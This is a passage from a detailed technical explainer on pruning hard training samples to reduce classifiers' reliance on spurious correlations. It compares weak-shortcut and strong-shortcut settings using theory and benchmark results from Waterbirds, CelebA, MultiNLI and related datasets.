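When the condition holds, the minority rate is negative, and the model at first gets worse on the minority samples. Fazla and Hashemi state in Theorem 1 that, for some period after training begins, the loss at the expected margin is below log 2 (about 0.69) for every majority sample and above log 2 for every minority sample. With two classes, a loss of log 2 corresponds to an EL2N score of about 0.71. Ranking samples by EL2N during that period would therefore put all minority samples at the hard end, even those whose birds are easy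 to recognize.

The required strength rises quickly as the majority share falls towards one half:

| Majority share α | 2α − 1 | Spurious strength needed, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (Waterbirds) | 0.90 | 1.11 times |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 10 times |

In Waterbirds, the background needs to be only 11% stronger than the bird. The eyeglasses task fits the model less well, because the absence of eyeglasses is hardly a feature of its own. If we count it as one anyway and assume equal numbers of men and women, α is 0.75 when half of the men wear eyeglasses and 0.55 when a tenth do. Eyeglasses would then have to be twice as strong as the facial features that distinguish the sexes in the first case, and ten times as strong in the second.

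The proof depends on strong assumptions. It assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide and its measure of similarity between inputs stays fixed during training. It also assumes that the data follow a spiked covariance model, in which a few directions hold all the signal. In this setup, the similarity of two samples depends only on whether their labels match and whether their spurious attributes match. Separate sets of weights process the core and spurious features, which is not true of an ordinary image network. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the initial period lasts, so a practitioner can't use it to determine whether a score measured after one epoch or ten falls within that period.

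To check the theory, Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and fed it the birds and backgrounds separately. For landbirds on land, its outputs for the background alone settled much faster than its outputs for the bird alone. They also trained a linear model on artificial data and report that the peak loss of the minority samples changed where the condition predicts. In that linear model, the strengths in the theorem correspond to the squares of the input sizes, so at α = 0.6 the spurious input should need to be only about 2.2 times as large as the core input, not five times. The theorem's "strength" is different from visible size, and nobody can determine it by looking at an image.

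The condition is also not quite the boundary that matters for pruning. In the simple model, all samples in a group have the same strengths, so even a small effect of the background would sort the groups perfectly. An extension by Fazla and Hashemi gives each sample its own strengths. The margin of sample k then starts to grow at the rate

(1/2n)(S_c βₖᶜ ± S_s βₖˢ)

with plus for majority samples and minus for minority samples. S_c is the sum of all core strengths, and S_s is the sum of the majority's spurious strengths minus the minority's. A minority image with a very clear bird can now rank as easier than a majority image with a vague one. Whether the ranking splits by background depends on how the background's effect compares with the variation in how recognizable the birds are. A dataset can be partly sorted, as MultiNLI is, and falling below the threshold does not guarantee an even spread.

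### What pruning the hard end does to Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, 240 of the 4,795 images (5.0%) are minority images. The hardest 10% is about 480 images, twice that number. If the minority images are the hardest in the dataset, pruning 10% removes all of them. The background then correctly predicts the label of every remaining image, up from 95%, so ordinary training has no examples that contradict the shortcut.

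Pruning each class separately, as Mulchandani and Kim do for weak features, does not protect the images that contradict the shortcut. The hardest 10% of the 1,113 waterbirds is 111 images, which could include all 56 on land. The hardest 10% of the 3,682 landbirds is 368 images, which could include all 184 on water.

Fazla and Hashemi measured the damage while testing EL2N as a baseline. They removed the 20% of training samples with the highest scores, retrained the model and compared it with one that had lost a random 20%. The figures are worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs for the pruned sets:

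| Dataset | Majority share | All data | Random 20% removed | Hardest 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 99.5% | 56.61% | 36.02% | 0.00% |
| Waterbirds | 95.0% | 81.15% | 79.44% | 28.56% |
| UrbanCars-B | 95.0% | 66.00% | 61.87% | 32.67% |
| MetaShift | 88.2% | 73.15% | 72.45% | 65.97% |

Colored MNIST links each digit to a color. UrbanCars-B contains urban and country cars on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs indoors or outdoors. Random removal lowered the Waterbirds score by less than two points, so the loss of more than 50 points comes from which images were removed, not how many.

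On Waterbirds, removing the hardest 20% of the images did most of the harm. Removing the hardest 40%, 60% or 80% left worst-group accuracy at 30.92%, 35.57% and 44.89%, slightly higher each time. We would expect this if the first 20%, about 960 images, already included nearly all the minority samples.

The loss on MetaShift was far smaller, about six points compared with random removal, and results varied by 3.45 points between runs. MetaShift has the weakest correlation of the four datasets. The paper lists its majority share as 88.2%, but the paper's counts of 1,500 and 300 images give 83.3%. Either figure would be the lowest in the table.

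All four datasets have strong correlations. The evidence that removing hard samples helps when the correlation is weak comes from the eyeglasses task and Hard ImageNet. Neither research group gradually strengthened one spurious feature and pruned the hardest samples at each step. Such an experiment would show at what strength pruning stops helping and starts to do harm.

### Which setting is more common

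Benchmarks probably make strong shortcuts look more typical than they are. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, compared them with datasets whose biases nobody had planted, using two measures. The magnitude of a feature a is

KL(P(y), P(y | a))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the label probabilities among samples with the feature differ from those in the whole dataset. The prevalence is the share of samples that contain at least one feature whose magnitude exceeds a chosen threshold.

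At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 1 in the benchmarks, so every sample contained a biased feature. It was 0.08 in COCO, a large photograph collection in which skateboards tend to appear with men, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants known for racial bias. This is partly because both values of a binary spurious attribute can be strongly biased only if the attribute is about as evenly divided as the label. Men are common in photographs and skateboards are not, so most images of men contain no skateboard and most images without a skateboard are nearly unbiased.

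By the same formula, Waterbirds has a prevalence of 1 because both backgrounds exceed the threshold, with magnitudes of about 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. In the eyeglasses task with 2,500 wearers among 10,000 people, eyeglasses have an infinite magnitude because no woman wears them, but having no eyeglasses has a magnitude of only 0.06, so the prevalence is 0.25. In prevalence, the eyeglasses task looks more like COCO than like Waterbirds.

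This makes a weak or rare spurious feature the better first guess for a dataset that nobody designed to be biased. It is only a guess because the measures cover only features that someone has already named and labeled, and an unnoticed hospital marker or watermark could still appear in most samples of one class.

### Checks without group labels

A practitioner can start by checking which samples a deliberately limited model misclassifies. Heavy regularization, such as strong weight decay, makes it hard for a network to memorize exceptions. When the spurious feature is strong, such a model classifies samples with the feature correctly early in training and misclassifies those without it. Several methods depend on this, including JTT, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's errors. If most of the misclassified waterbirds are on land, the spurious feature is strong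 and the hardest samples should stay.

If the errors show no visible pattern, the shortcut may be weak or absent, or the person looking may not have recognized the feature. Mulchandani and Kim found that this approach could not separate men with eyeglasses from men without them, even when half of the men wore them. The model could classify most men from their faces, so both kinds of portrait were about equally easy to classify. Kuang and colleagues similarly found that debiasing methods built on a biased model failed when the prevalence of bias was low.

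Even when the errors show a visible pattern, some will not fit it. According to *Echoes* (2023), the samples that a biased model misclassifies early in training are mostly minority samples but include some from the majority. The errors are therefore accurate enough to reveal a strong shortcut, but not to serve as exact group labels.

Labeling a small sample by hand gives a more direct answer. The practitioner ranks the images in each class by difficulty, divides them into quartiles, draws a few at random from each quartile and records whether the suspected feature is present. For example, suppose the practitioner draws 50 images from each quartile of one Waterbirds class. If all the minority images are in the hardest quartile, about 10 of the 50 drawn from it will have the wrong background, and none of those drawn from the other quartiles will. If the minority images are spread evenly, each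 set of 50 will have two or three.

Rare features need more labels. If 10% of a class contains the feature and those samples are distributed across difficulty levels as in MultiNLI, the feature will appear in about 20% of the easiest quartile and 6% of the hardest. With 50 samples from each quartile, that is 10 against 3, a difference of only about two standard errors, which rises to about three with 100 samples from each. Because a quartile is much wider than a typical cut, it also helps to check the samples next in line for deletion. If minority images fill half of the hardest 10% of a class, 50 images from that tenth are enough to reveal the problem, since about 25 of them will be minority images.

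The last check is to remove the hardest 5% or 10% of samples, retrain from the original starting weights, and compare the result with a model trained after removing the same number of samples at random. Average accuracy is a poor guide here. When Fazla and Hashemi removed the hardest 20% of Waterbirds, average accuracy was 94.81%, compared with 97.83% after random removal. That three-point loss could look like a normal effect of pruning, but worst-group accuracy had fallen by 51 points.

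The trial therefore needs test samples that contradict the suspected shortcut, such as women with eyeglasses. With a hundred of them, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of at most five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse like the one on Waterbirds, but not to confirm a gain of a few points.

All three checks require a person to suspect a particular feature or recognize one in the images. Mulchandani and Kim write that their technique needs no inferred domain knowledge, no information about which samples contain the spurious feature and no human intervention. This is true of the pruning step when the feature is weak, but the user must still decide whether it is weak, and their paper gives no way to test this without labels. For strong features, their method uses group labels.

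No established test appears to make this decision automatically. Recent work on discovering biases comes closest. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) describes CHORD, a method that needs no group labels. It proposes bias patterns from several representations of the same samples and tests each pattern in the features of the model under repair. A pattern found this way could replace some of the hand labeling in the quartile check, but finding one does not show that the hardest samples are safe to delete.

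A dataset can also contain both a weak shortcut and a strong one. Fazla and Hashemi extended their model to several spurious features, whose effects on a sample's margin add up. A sample initially gets harder when the features pointing to the wrong class outweigh the core feature and the spurious features pointing to the right class. Pruning to remove a weak shortcut, such as eyeglasses, could therefore delete the few samples that contradict a strong one, such as a studio background. The quartile check has to cover every feature the practitioner suspects, not just the one that prompted the pruning.

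If the checks remain unclear, keeping the hard samples is safer, because deleting them when the spurious feature is strong can lower worst-group accuracy by 50 points. Keeping them when the feature is weak leaves the existing shortcut in place.

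## Pruning without group labels when the shortcut is weak

For a weak shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim propose a procedure that needs only the training samples and their class labels:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset with ERM for a few epochs.
2. Compute the EL2N score of every training sample from that network's predictions.
3. Sort the samples by score within each class.
4. Remove the same percentage of every class, starting with the highest scores.
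5. Discard the network, return to the original starting weights and train on the remaining samples for the full number of epochs.

The architecture, loss and optimizer stay the same, so an existing training script needs only a scoring function and a filter. The procedure works without identifying the spurious feature, but it relies on samples with that feature being spread evenly across the difficulty ranking. Removing the hardest samples then also removes the hard ones that contain the spurious feature, which contribute most to learning the shortcut.

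### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 5,000 images in class A and 5,000 in class B, and 1,000 of the images in class A contain the spurious feature. If difficulty is unrelated to the feature, each tenth of class A contains about 100 carriers. Pruning 10% of each class then has this effect:

| | Before | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, carriers | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Class A, clean | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 |
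| Class B, clean | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

By chance alone, the 500 images removed from class A would include 100 carriers on average, and usually between 83 and 117.

The feature still appears in 20% of class A and never in class B, so comparing its frequency before and after pruning would show no improvement. But the 900 remaining carriers are the ones whose core features the network learns most easily. Someone who knew which images had the feature could have removed the same 100 carriers without also removing 900 clean images.

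Removing the hardest tenth of the carriers helps much only if they have far more than a tenth of the influence. As a rough illustration, suppose the carriers are ranked from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and each one's contribution to the shortcut is proportional to its rank to the power k. The hardest tenth then supplies 1 − 0.9^(k+1) of the total, which is 19% for k = 1, 47% for k = 5 and 69% for k = 10. Real contributions may not add up this neatly, but a 10% cut can remove most of the reliance only if influence rises very steeply among the hardest carriers. The faster-than-linear growth that Mulchandani and Kim saw on CIFAR-10S is some evidence that it does.

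### Why the ranking is per class

Some classes are harder than others, and pruning by a single ranking of the whole dataset would mostly delete images from those classes. Suppose class B is harder than class A, and the hardest 1,000 images overall include 800 from B and only 200 from A. Pruning them removes about 40 carriers instead of 100. It also leaves 4,800 images in A and 4,200 in B, which makes the retrained model more likely to predict "A" in uncertain cases, the same error the shortcut causes.

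Dharmasiri and colleagues warn that data selection can unbalance the classes and, when little data remains, exclude some of them. They also select an equal proportion of each class, so that class imbalance doesn't distort their results on spurious correlations. The problem extends beyond shortcuts. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning algorithms can produce highly biased classifiers. Selecting an equal proportion of each class is a reasonable default, but their method of keeping more samples from the harder classes is also defensible.

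### Settings

Mulchandani and Kim used stochastic gradient descent with a weight decay of 0.0001 on all three image datasets in which they study weak features.

| | CIFAR-10S | CelebA | Hard ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Pretraining | None | ImageNet | ImageNet |
| Full training | 160 epochs | 25 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Scores computed after | Epoch 10 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 1 |
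| Learning rate | 0.1, then 0.01 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64 | 128 |

"Early in training" means 2% of the way through on Hard ImageNet, 6% on CIFAR-10S and 40% on CelebA. Scoring later takes more computation. With a 10% cut, the scoring run and the final run on CelebA together take about as much computation as 32.5 epochs on the full data, compared with 25 for ordinary training. On Hard ImageNet, they take about 46 instead of 50.

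### Results on CelebA and Hard ImageNet

Mulchandani and Kim pruned 10, 25, 40, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 97% of CelebA, removing the hardest samples in one series of runs and the easiest in another, and compared both with the unpruned data. They report that removing a small fraction of the hardest samples gave high accuracy on women with eyeglasses. They plot the results without giving the values, so the size of the gain at each pruning level is uncertain. The accuracy scale on the CelebA plot stops at 80%, which suggests that even the best model misclassified at least one in five of these women.

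Results for the largest cuts are hard to interpret because the network makes far fewer weight updates. Removing 97% of the 10,000 images leaves 300, which make five batches of up to 64. Over 25 epochs, that gives about 125 updates, compared with about 3,900 on the full data. Dharmasiri and colleagues keep the number of updates fixed by training for more epochs on smaller sets. Mulchandani and Kim mention no such adjustment, so a network trained on 3% of the data may do badly simply because it has had too few updates.

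For Hard ImageNet, they used 100 ski photographs drawn at random and 59 dog-sled photographs in which the shared cues, such as snow and trees, were minimal. They then counted how many dog-sled test images the network labeled "ski". The shares they pruned look modest as percentages and tiny as counts:

| Share pruned | Ski images removed | Dog-sled images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | About 2 |
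| 6.66% | About 7 | About 4 |
| 10% | 10 | About 6 |
| 20% | 20 | About 12 |

They again report that removing a small fraction of the hardest samples reduced reliance on the shortcut. The scale for spurious misclassifications runs from 15% to 35%, so pruning appears to have reduced the confusion without ending it. Some of the remaining confusion may be ordinary difficulty in telling two winter scenes apart, made worse by having fewer training images of dog sleds than of skis. Pruning an equal share of each class does not change that imbalance.

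Small test sets add uncertainty. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class. If the dog-sled test images came from there, a rate of 25% would have a standard error of about six percentage points, and differences between neighbouring shares could easily be due to chance.

These runs are in one respect more convincing than removing only men with eyeglasses, which could simply have made the classifier more likely to predict "female". They also remove the hardest samples of women, so most of that shift should cancel out.

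Cleaner training data could still explain part of the gain. *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification* tested pruning by EL2N on a sexism dataset built to avoid spurious correlations, and found that removing hard-to-classify items was still promising. Comparing accuracy for women with and without eyeglasses would help separate the two explanations. If accuracy rises by a similar amount in both groups, better data is the more likely cause. If it rises mainly for women with eyeglasses, the model has probably come to rely less on the eyeglasses.

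No one appears to have published an independent replication of either result. The closest later use is by Fazla and Hashemi, who cite the finding as a reason to discard majority samples with hard core features. But they work with strong shortcuts and first separate the difficulty of the core feature from that of the spurious one. Good results from their method would support the idea behind the pruning, but would not show that deleting the samples with the highest plain EL2N scores is enough.

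### The choices left to the user

Mulchandani and Kim emphasize that they did no hyperparameter tuning. They contrast this with a finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) that leading methods fail unless tuned on validation data resembling the test distribution. Such data would have to include women with eyeglasses, which is the kind of information practitioners lack when they don't know the shortcut.

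The procedure still has settings to choose. Mulchandani and Kim used the same pretrained network, learning rate and weight decay for CelebA and Hard ImageNet, but computed the scores after epoch 10 for one and epoch 1 for the other. They do not explain the difference, and they plot several pruned shares without giving a rule for picking one in advance. "No tuning" is best read as meaning that they did not use group labels to search for the best values, not that the values are unimportant.

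Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, makes a similar complaint about methods that detect strong shortcuts from early training. Researchers must choose which epoch to use, and they typically do so with group-labeled validation data, the supervision these methods were meant to avoid. Kumar instead blurs each training image after the network has converged and records whether the predicted class changes. This removes the choice of epoch but adds a choice of blur, and the evidence is a single run on Waterbirds. Nobody appears to have tried this method as a difficulty score for weak shortcuts.

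Without group labels, a practitioner can look for an epoch that gives a stable ranking by training two networks with different random seeds and comparing the hardest 10% of each class. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10% of those samples by chance. If the overlap at epoch 1 is only 30%, the cut would depend heavily on the seed, and a later epoch or an average over several runs would be safer. The epoch should not be too late, however, because a network's scores all approach zero once it has fitted the data. Stability is a sensible requirement, but it has not been shown to identify the epoch that best removes a shortcut.

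The choice of score matters too. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested scores based on distances between samples in the features of a pretrained network. On three realistic datasets with known spurious correlations, these scores were almost useless for finding the samples that contradicted the correlation. On UrbanCars-C, for example, a score based on distance from the class center had an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for guessing. EL2N did substantially better than guessing, which is a drawback if the user has mistaken a strong shortcut for a weak one. A distance score would do less damage in that case and needs no scoring epoch, but it is unknown whether it would find the samples that teach a weak shortcut.

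Choosing how much to prune is harder, because ordinary validation data can show whether pruning lowers accuracy but not whether it reduces reliance on the shortcut. A validation set drawn from the same source as the CelebA training set has no women with eyeglasses, so a model that relies on eyeglasses may score as well on it as one that does not. This limits Kim's suggestion in NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI* (2025) that practitioners with unexplained performance problems could use the technique to determine whether a spurious correlation exists. They could do so only if they already had test samples on which the model fails.

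A cautious approach is to repeat the comparison between pruning and random deletion while removing a larger share of the samples each time, starting at 5%. The search stops when the pruned model's validation accuracy falls below that of the model trained after random deletion by more than the usual variation between runs. This sets an upper limit on the share to prune, and the best value may be well below it.

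Very large cuts are also risky because they leave only the most typical samples of each class. Dharmasiri and colleagues found that very small, highly typical subsets can give high average accuracy that hides poor accuracy on some groups. Fazla and Hashemi exclude samples with difficult core features only when they keep a large enough part of the dataset. When they keep less, they draw majority samples from every level of difficulty, because easy samples alone are not diverse enough.

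Samples that contradict the suspected shortcut would make the choice much easier, but a handful is not enough. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used some validation sets with only two samples per minority group, and describes model selection on them as inherently unreliable. With two samples, a group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 100% in about half of such tests and 0% in about one in eleven.

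### What else is at the hard end

A high difficulty score means only that the network's prediction was far from the label. These invented examples would all rank as fairly hard or very hard:

| Sample labeled "male" | Probability of "male" | EL2N |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with the wrong label | 0.02 | 1.39 |
| A man with long hair and stage make-up | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| A face too blurred to classify | 0.50 | 0.71 |

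Deleting annotation mistakes improves the data, but the score does not separate them from samples of unusual men, whose removal may not help. Dharmasiri and colleagues note that samples can be hard for many reasons, and that not all hard samples help a model generalize.

Wrong labels also affect how much pruning is necessary. If 2% of the labels in a class are wrong and the network confidently predicts a different label for each, pruning the hardest 2% of the class removes little else. Most of the correctly labeled hard samples that contain the shortcut remain, and removing them takes a larger cut. A dataset with clean labels might need a smaller cut than a noisy one with the same shortcut.

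A wrong label can also teach the shortcut. If a woman with eyeglasses is labeled "male", her eyeglasses match the label but her face does not, so the network can fit the label by relying on the eyeglasses. If CelebA's hardest images include several like her, some of the benefit of pruning comes from removing mislabeled images. Mulchandani and Kim do not report how many of the images they removed had wrong labels.

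### The long-tail objection

Deleting unusual but valid samples conflicts with an argument in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020). Natural data has a long tail, with a few common kinds of image and a great many rare ones. A training set may contain only one or two samples of a rare kind, which is too few for a network to learn a general pattern, so it has to memorize them. Memorizing them is still useful because similar images will appear in the test data.

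They define a sample's memorization score as the difference between two probabilities:

P(correct on the sample, trained with it) − P(correct on the sample, trained without it)

If the network classifies a photo of a man correctly 95% of the time when the photo is in the training set, and 20% of the time when it isn't, the photo's score is 0.75. Estimating these scores involved training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. Removing samples with high scores lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. For some pairs of similar images, having one in the training set made the network much more likely to classify the other correctly at test time.

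These are largely the samples that pruning by difficulty targets. Fazla and Hashemi cite a result that a sample's total loss over training bounds its memorization score, so a sample the network has to memorize cannot have had a low loss throughout.

Mulchandani and Kim do not address this argument directly, but one of their results can be used to answer it. When they removed the hard samples of men with eyeglasses from CelebA, overall test accuracy did not drop significantly, and they conclude that those samples contribute little to generalization. In NC State's release, Kim says more broadly that removing a small part of the data avoids significant adverse effects.

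The reply is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, it covers only the removal of carriers, but pruning without group labels also removes many clean samples, about nine for every carrier in the example of 10,000 images. Second, Mulchandani and Kim plot overall accuracy for the label-free runs but draw no conclusion from it in their text.

Overall accuracy is also a poor way to detect damage to rare cases. Suppose 100 rare kinds of image each make up 0.02% of the data, or 2% together, and pruning lowers accuracy on them from 70% to 20%. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. On a test set of 2,000 images, a model with 95% accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the drop could be mistaken for chance variation. Pruning might also improve accuracy for women with eyeglasses and reduce it for men with long hair, and neither change would be visible in the overall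 accuracy.

Looking through the samples before deleting them reduces this risk. Reviewing a 10% cut of 10,000 images, or 1,000 images, takes about an hour and a half at five seconds each. The reviewer can correct wrong labels and put back unusual images that are clearly valid. But a valid, unusual image that contains the spurious feature is the kind of sample that teaches the shortcut, and a reviewer who doesn't know the feature cannot recognize such an image. Collecting more images of the same rare kind, from both classes and in varied settings, would be better than restoring the original few.

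## Pruning when the shortcut is strong

When the shortcut is strong, the samples worth deleting are majority samples with hard core features, but a plain difficulty ranking mixes them with easy samples. A practitioner therefore has to separate majority from minority samples before deleting anything. This is simple with group labels. Without them, the practitioner can train two extra models, one to score the background and one to score the bird.

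### Pruning with group labels

For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim prune only the hardest samples that contain the spurious feature of their own class:

1. Divide the training set into groups by label and spurious feature.
2. Train a network on all the data for a few epochs and compute each sample's EL2N score.
3. Rank the samples within each majority group.
4. Delete the chosen share of each majority group, starting with the hardest samples, and keep every minority sample.
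5. If one class is much larger than the other, delete more of its majority samples until the classes are the same size.
6. Return to the original starting weights and train on the remaining samples.

Ranking samples within a group solves the problem that makes EL2N misleading on the whole dataset. All waterbirds on water have a helpful background, so differences in their scores should come mostly from the birds. Some will still come from the background, since a murky pond is a weaker cue than an open ocean.

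In MultiNLI, the spurious feature is a negation word for the contradiction class and the absence of one for the other two classes. The rule therefore deletes hard contradictions with a negation word and hard examples of the other classes without one. It keeps all contradictions without a negation word. These examples contradict the shortcut, but such a group is not always small. There are 57,498 of them, while fewer than 15,000 examples across all three classes contain a negation word.

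Mulchandani and Kim report that the method works across a wide range of pruning percentages. They tested 25, 50 and 75% on Waterbirds, and 20, 25 and 33% on MultiNLI. They report worst-group accuracy of 90.9% on Waterbirds and 75.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 74.8% and 65.9% for ERM, but don't say which percentages produced these figures. They list group labels as available for both training and validation, so a user could choose the percentage by its effect on the worst group.

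The Waterbirds percentages understate how much data the method deletes, because they leave out the step that equalizes the classes. Suppose it first prunes the same share of both majority groups and then shrinks the landbirds on land until the classes match. This is one reading of the procedure, and it would leave these counts:

| Share pruned | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Total left |
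|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 793 | 56 | 665 | 184 | 1,698 |
| 50% | 529 | 56 | 401 | 184 | 1,170 |
| 75% | 264 | 56 | 136 | 184 | 640 |

Even the mildest setting deletes about 65% of the original 4,795 images, which is hard to reconcile with Mulchandani and Kim's conclusion that robustness requires removing only a few training instances. The deletions also weaken the correlation. The background matches the label in 95% of the original images, but in only 86% of those left at the 25% setting and 63% at the 75% setting.

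The gain on Waterbirds could therefore come from better balance and have little to do with which majority images the method deletes. A comparison by Fazla and Hashemi supports this explanation for small training sets. They cut Waterbirds to 10% of its size by keeping all the minority images and a random selection of majority images, and reached a WGA of 92.7%.

### Scoring the background and the bird separately

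Without group labels, a single difficulty score mixes the effects of the spurious and core features. In August 2026, Fazla and Hashemi presented a method to separate them by training two models in sequence, the first meant to learn the spurious feature and the second the core feature.

The first model, f_s, trains on the whole dataset. After each epoch, Fazla and Hashemi give every sample a new weight:

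λᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ / median(ℓ))

Here ℓᵢ is the model's current loss on sample i, and the median is taken over all training samples. If the median loss is 0.1, a waterbird on a lake with a loss of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.61. A waterbird in a forest with a loss of 1.5 gets a weight below one millionth, so the model almost stops learning from it. The process reinforces itself because samples with low loss gain weight and their loss then falls further. Dividing by the median keeps the weights in a useful range as losses fall. The formula comes from work on fine-tuning, where giving more weight to easy samples helps a model retain what it has already learned.

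This works when the spurious feature is the one the model learns first, which is the condition that Fazla and Hashemi derived for strong shortcuts. The first model trains for only a tenth of the usual number of epochs, or 30 on Waterbirds. They then freeze its weights, reset the sample weights so that each class counts equally, and train the second model, f_c, on this loss:

Σᵢ λᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f_c(xᵢ) + log f_s(xᵢ))

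In this formula, f_s(xᵢ) is the first model's list of class probabilities. The second model's output f_c(xᵢ) contains logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Adding the logarithms of the first model's probabilities to these logits makes the combined prediction for class k proportional to f_s,k · exp(f_c,k). The second model therefore starts from the first model's answer and only has to learn corrections to it.

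Suppose the first model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 for any lake and 0.05 for any forest, and the second model still gives both classes equal logits. The combined probability for a waterbird is then 0.95 on a lake, with a loss of 0.05, and 0.05 in a forest, with a loss of 3.0. The remaining error is 0.95 for the forest image and 0.05 for the lake image, so the forest image produces a gradient 19 times as large at the second model's logits. To raise the forest image's combined probability to 0.95, those logits have to favor "waterbird" by 5.9. The background cannot supply this evidence, so the second model has to find it in the bird or memorize the image.

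Each sample then gets two scores, which are its average losses over the training of each model:

TCSL_s(x) = (1/T_s) Σₜ ℓ(y, f_s(x; Wₜˢ))

TCSL_c(x) = (1/T_c) Σₜ ℓ(y, f_c(x; Wₜᶜ))

TCSL stands for two-stage cumulative sample loss. T_s and T_c are the numbers of epochs, and Wₜ is a model's weights after epoch t. A high spurious score (TCSL_s) means the background did not help predict the label, which usually indicates a minority sample. A high core score (TCSL_c) means the bird was hard to learn. TCSL averages over all epochs, so it doesn't require choosing a single epoch for scoring the way EL2N does.

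### Selecting the samples to keep

The selection algorithm takes the two scores and r, the share of the dataset to keep. It first divides the samples into two clusters with a weighted form of k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster center and then recomputes the centers. Each point is the list of a sample's losses under the first model, one per epoch. The algorithm weights each sample by its spurious score when computing the centers, so samples with high losses count for more.

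The cluster with high losses should contain the minority samples. The algorithm keeps all of them, or a random selection if there are more than the share r allows. It then fills the remaining places from the other cluster in one of two ways:

- If r is at least 0.4, it takes the samples with the lowest core scores, so it deletes the majority samples whose core features are hardest.
- If r is below 0.4, it sorts the samples by core score into 50 bins of equal size and draws from each bin in turn, so every level of difficulty is represented.

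Colored MNIST is an exception. Fazla and Hashemi always take the images with the lowest core scores there, because they found that the scores of such simple images vary too little.

With perfect clustering, keeping 10% of Waterbirds would give a nearly ideal training set. The 240 minority images would fill half of the 480 places. Drawing the other half from the majority groups without regard to class would add about 184 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on water. The minority groups contain the same numbers of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so the background would carry almost no information about the label in the selected set.

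### Results on four image datasets

Fazla and Hashemi tested the method on Waterbirds, Colored MNIST, MetaShift and UrbanCars-B. They kept 10, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the data and retrained an ordinary class-balanced ERM model on it, averaging the results over three runs. These are the worst-group accuracies (%) when they kept 10%:

| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
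|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 81.15 | 56.61 | 73.15 | 66.00 |
| Random 10% | 62.15 | 1.82 | 65.97 | 51.07 |
| Hardest 10% by EL2N | 88.13 | 52.67 | 35.19 | 28.53 |
| D2 (EL2N with CLIP features) | 90.39 | 28.18 | 78.01 | 58.40 |
| Minority first, then random majority (uses group labels) | 92.67 | 71.68 | 70.14 | 84.00 |
| Fazla and Hashemi | 91.91 | 83.37 | 79.40 | 84.27 |

D2 is an existing selection method that combines each sample's difficulty with its similarity to other samples, measured here with CLIP, a large pretrained image and text model.

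The paper gives three figures for the gain over ERM on Waterbirds: 11.33 points in the introduction, 10.44 in the results section, and 10.76 in a later table. The figure to use is 10.76, because it matches the difference between the accuracies in the paper's tables, 81.15% and 91.91%.

Keeping only the *hardest* 10% of samples by plain EL2N also raises WGA on Waterbirds, by seven points. This is the opposite of the advice for weak shortcuts, but it makes sense if minority images make up about half of that 10%. On UrbanCars-B and MetaShift, however, the same method cuts WGA by more than half. Dharmasiri and colleagues likewise found that selecting difficult samples can lower a dataset's bias level without reliably making the trained model robust.

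Among the debiasing methods that Fazla and Hashemi list for Waterbirds, only one has a higher WGA (92.1%) than the new method, and it retrains the last layer of a network on group-balanced validation data. The new method reduces average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. Keeping 20% of the data instead of 10% gives an average accuracy of 96.7% and a WGA of 90.6%, which many users would prefer.

Training on 10% of the data doesn't save computation here, because Fazla and Hashemi train for ten times as many epochs to keep the number of weight updates constant. Scoring takes about 1.1 times as much computation as an ordinary training run, so the whole procedure takes about 2.1 times as much. But the selected set can be reused. When Fazla and Hashemi selected samples with one network and trained three other architectures on them, WGA was between 4 and 28 points higher than with ERM, depending on the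 dataset and architecture.

### Evidence that deleting hard majority samples helps

The headline result on Waterbirds is not evidence for deleting hard samples, because the algorithm draws from every level of difficulty when it keeps only 10%. The larger sets are a better test. When the algorithm keeps 40% or more, it deletes the majority samples with the hardest core features. Fazla and Hashemi also report results for sets of the same size that keep the true minority samples and a random part of the majority. In each cell below, the first WGA is for random deletion and the second is for deletion by core score:

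| Share kept | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86.6 / 88.6 | 66.0 / 75.8 | 78.7 / 82.6 | 76.3 / 81.9 |
| 60% | 83.5 / 83.5 | 54.1 / 70.8 | 75.2 / 79.4 | 72.8 / 80.4 |
| 80% | 81.5 / 83.7 | 48.3 / 62.1 | 72.5 / 74.5 | 70.3 / 73.9 |

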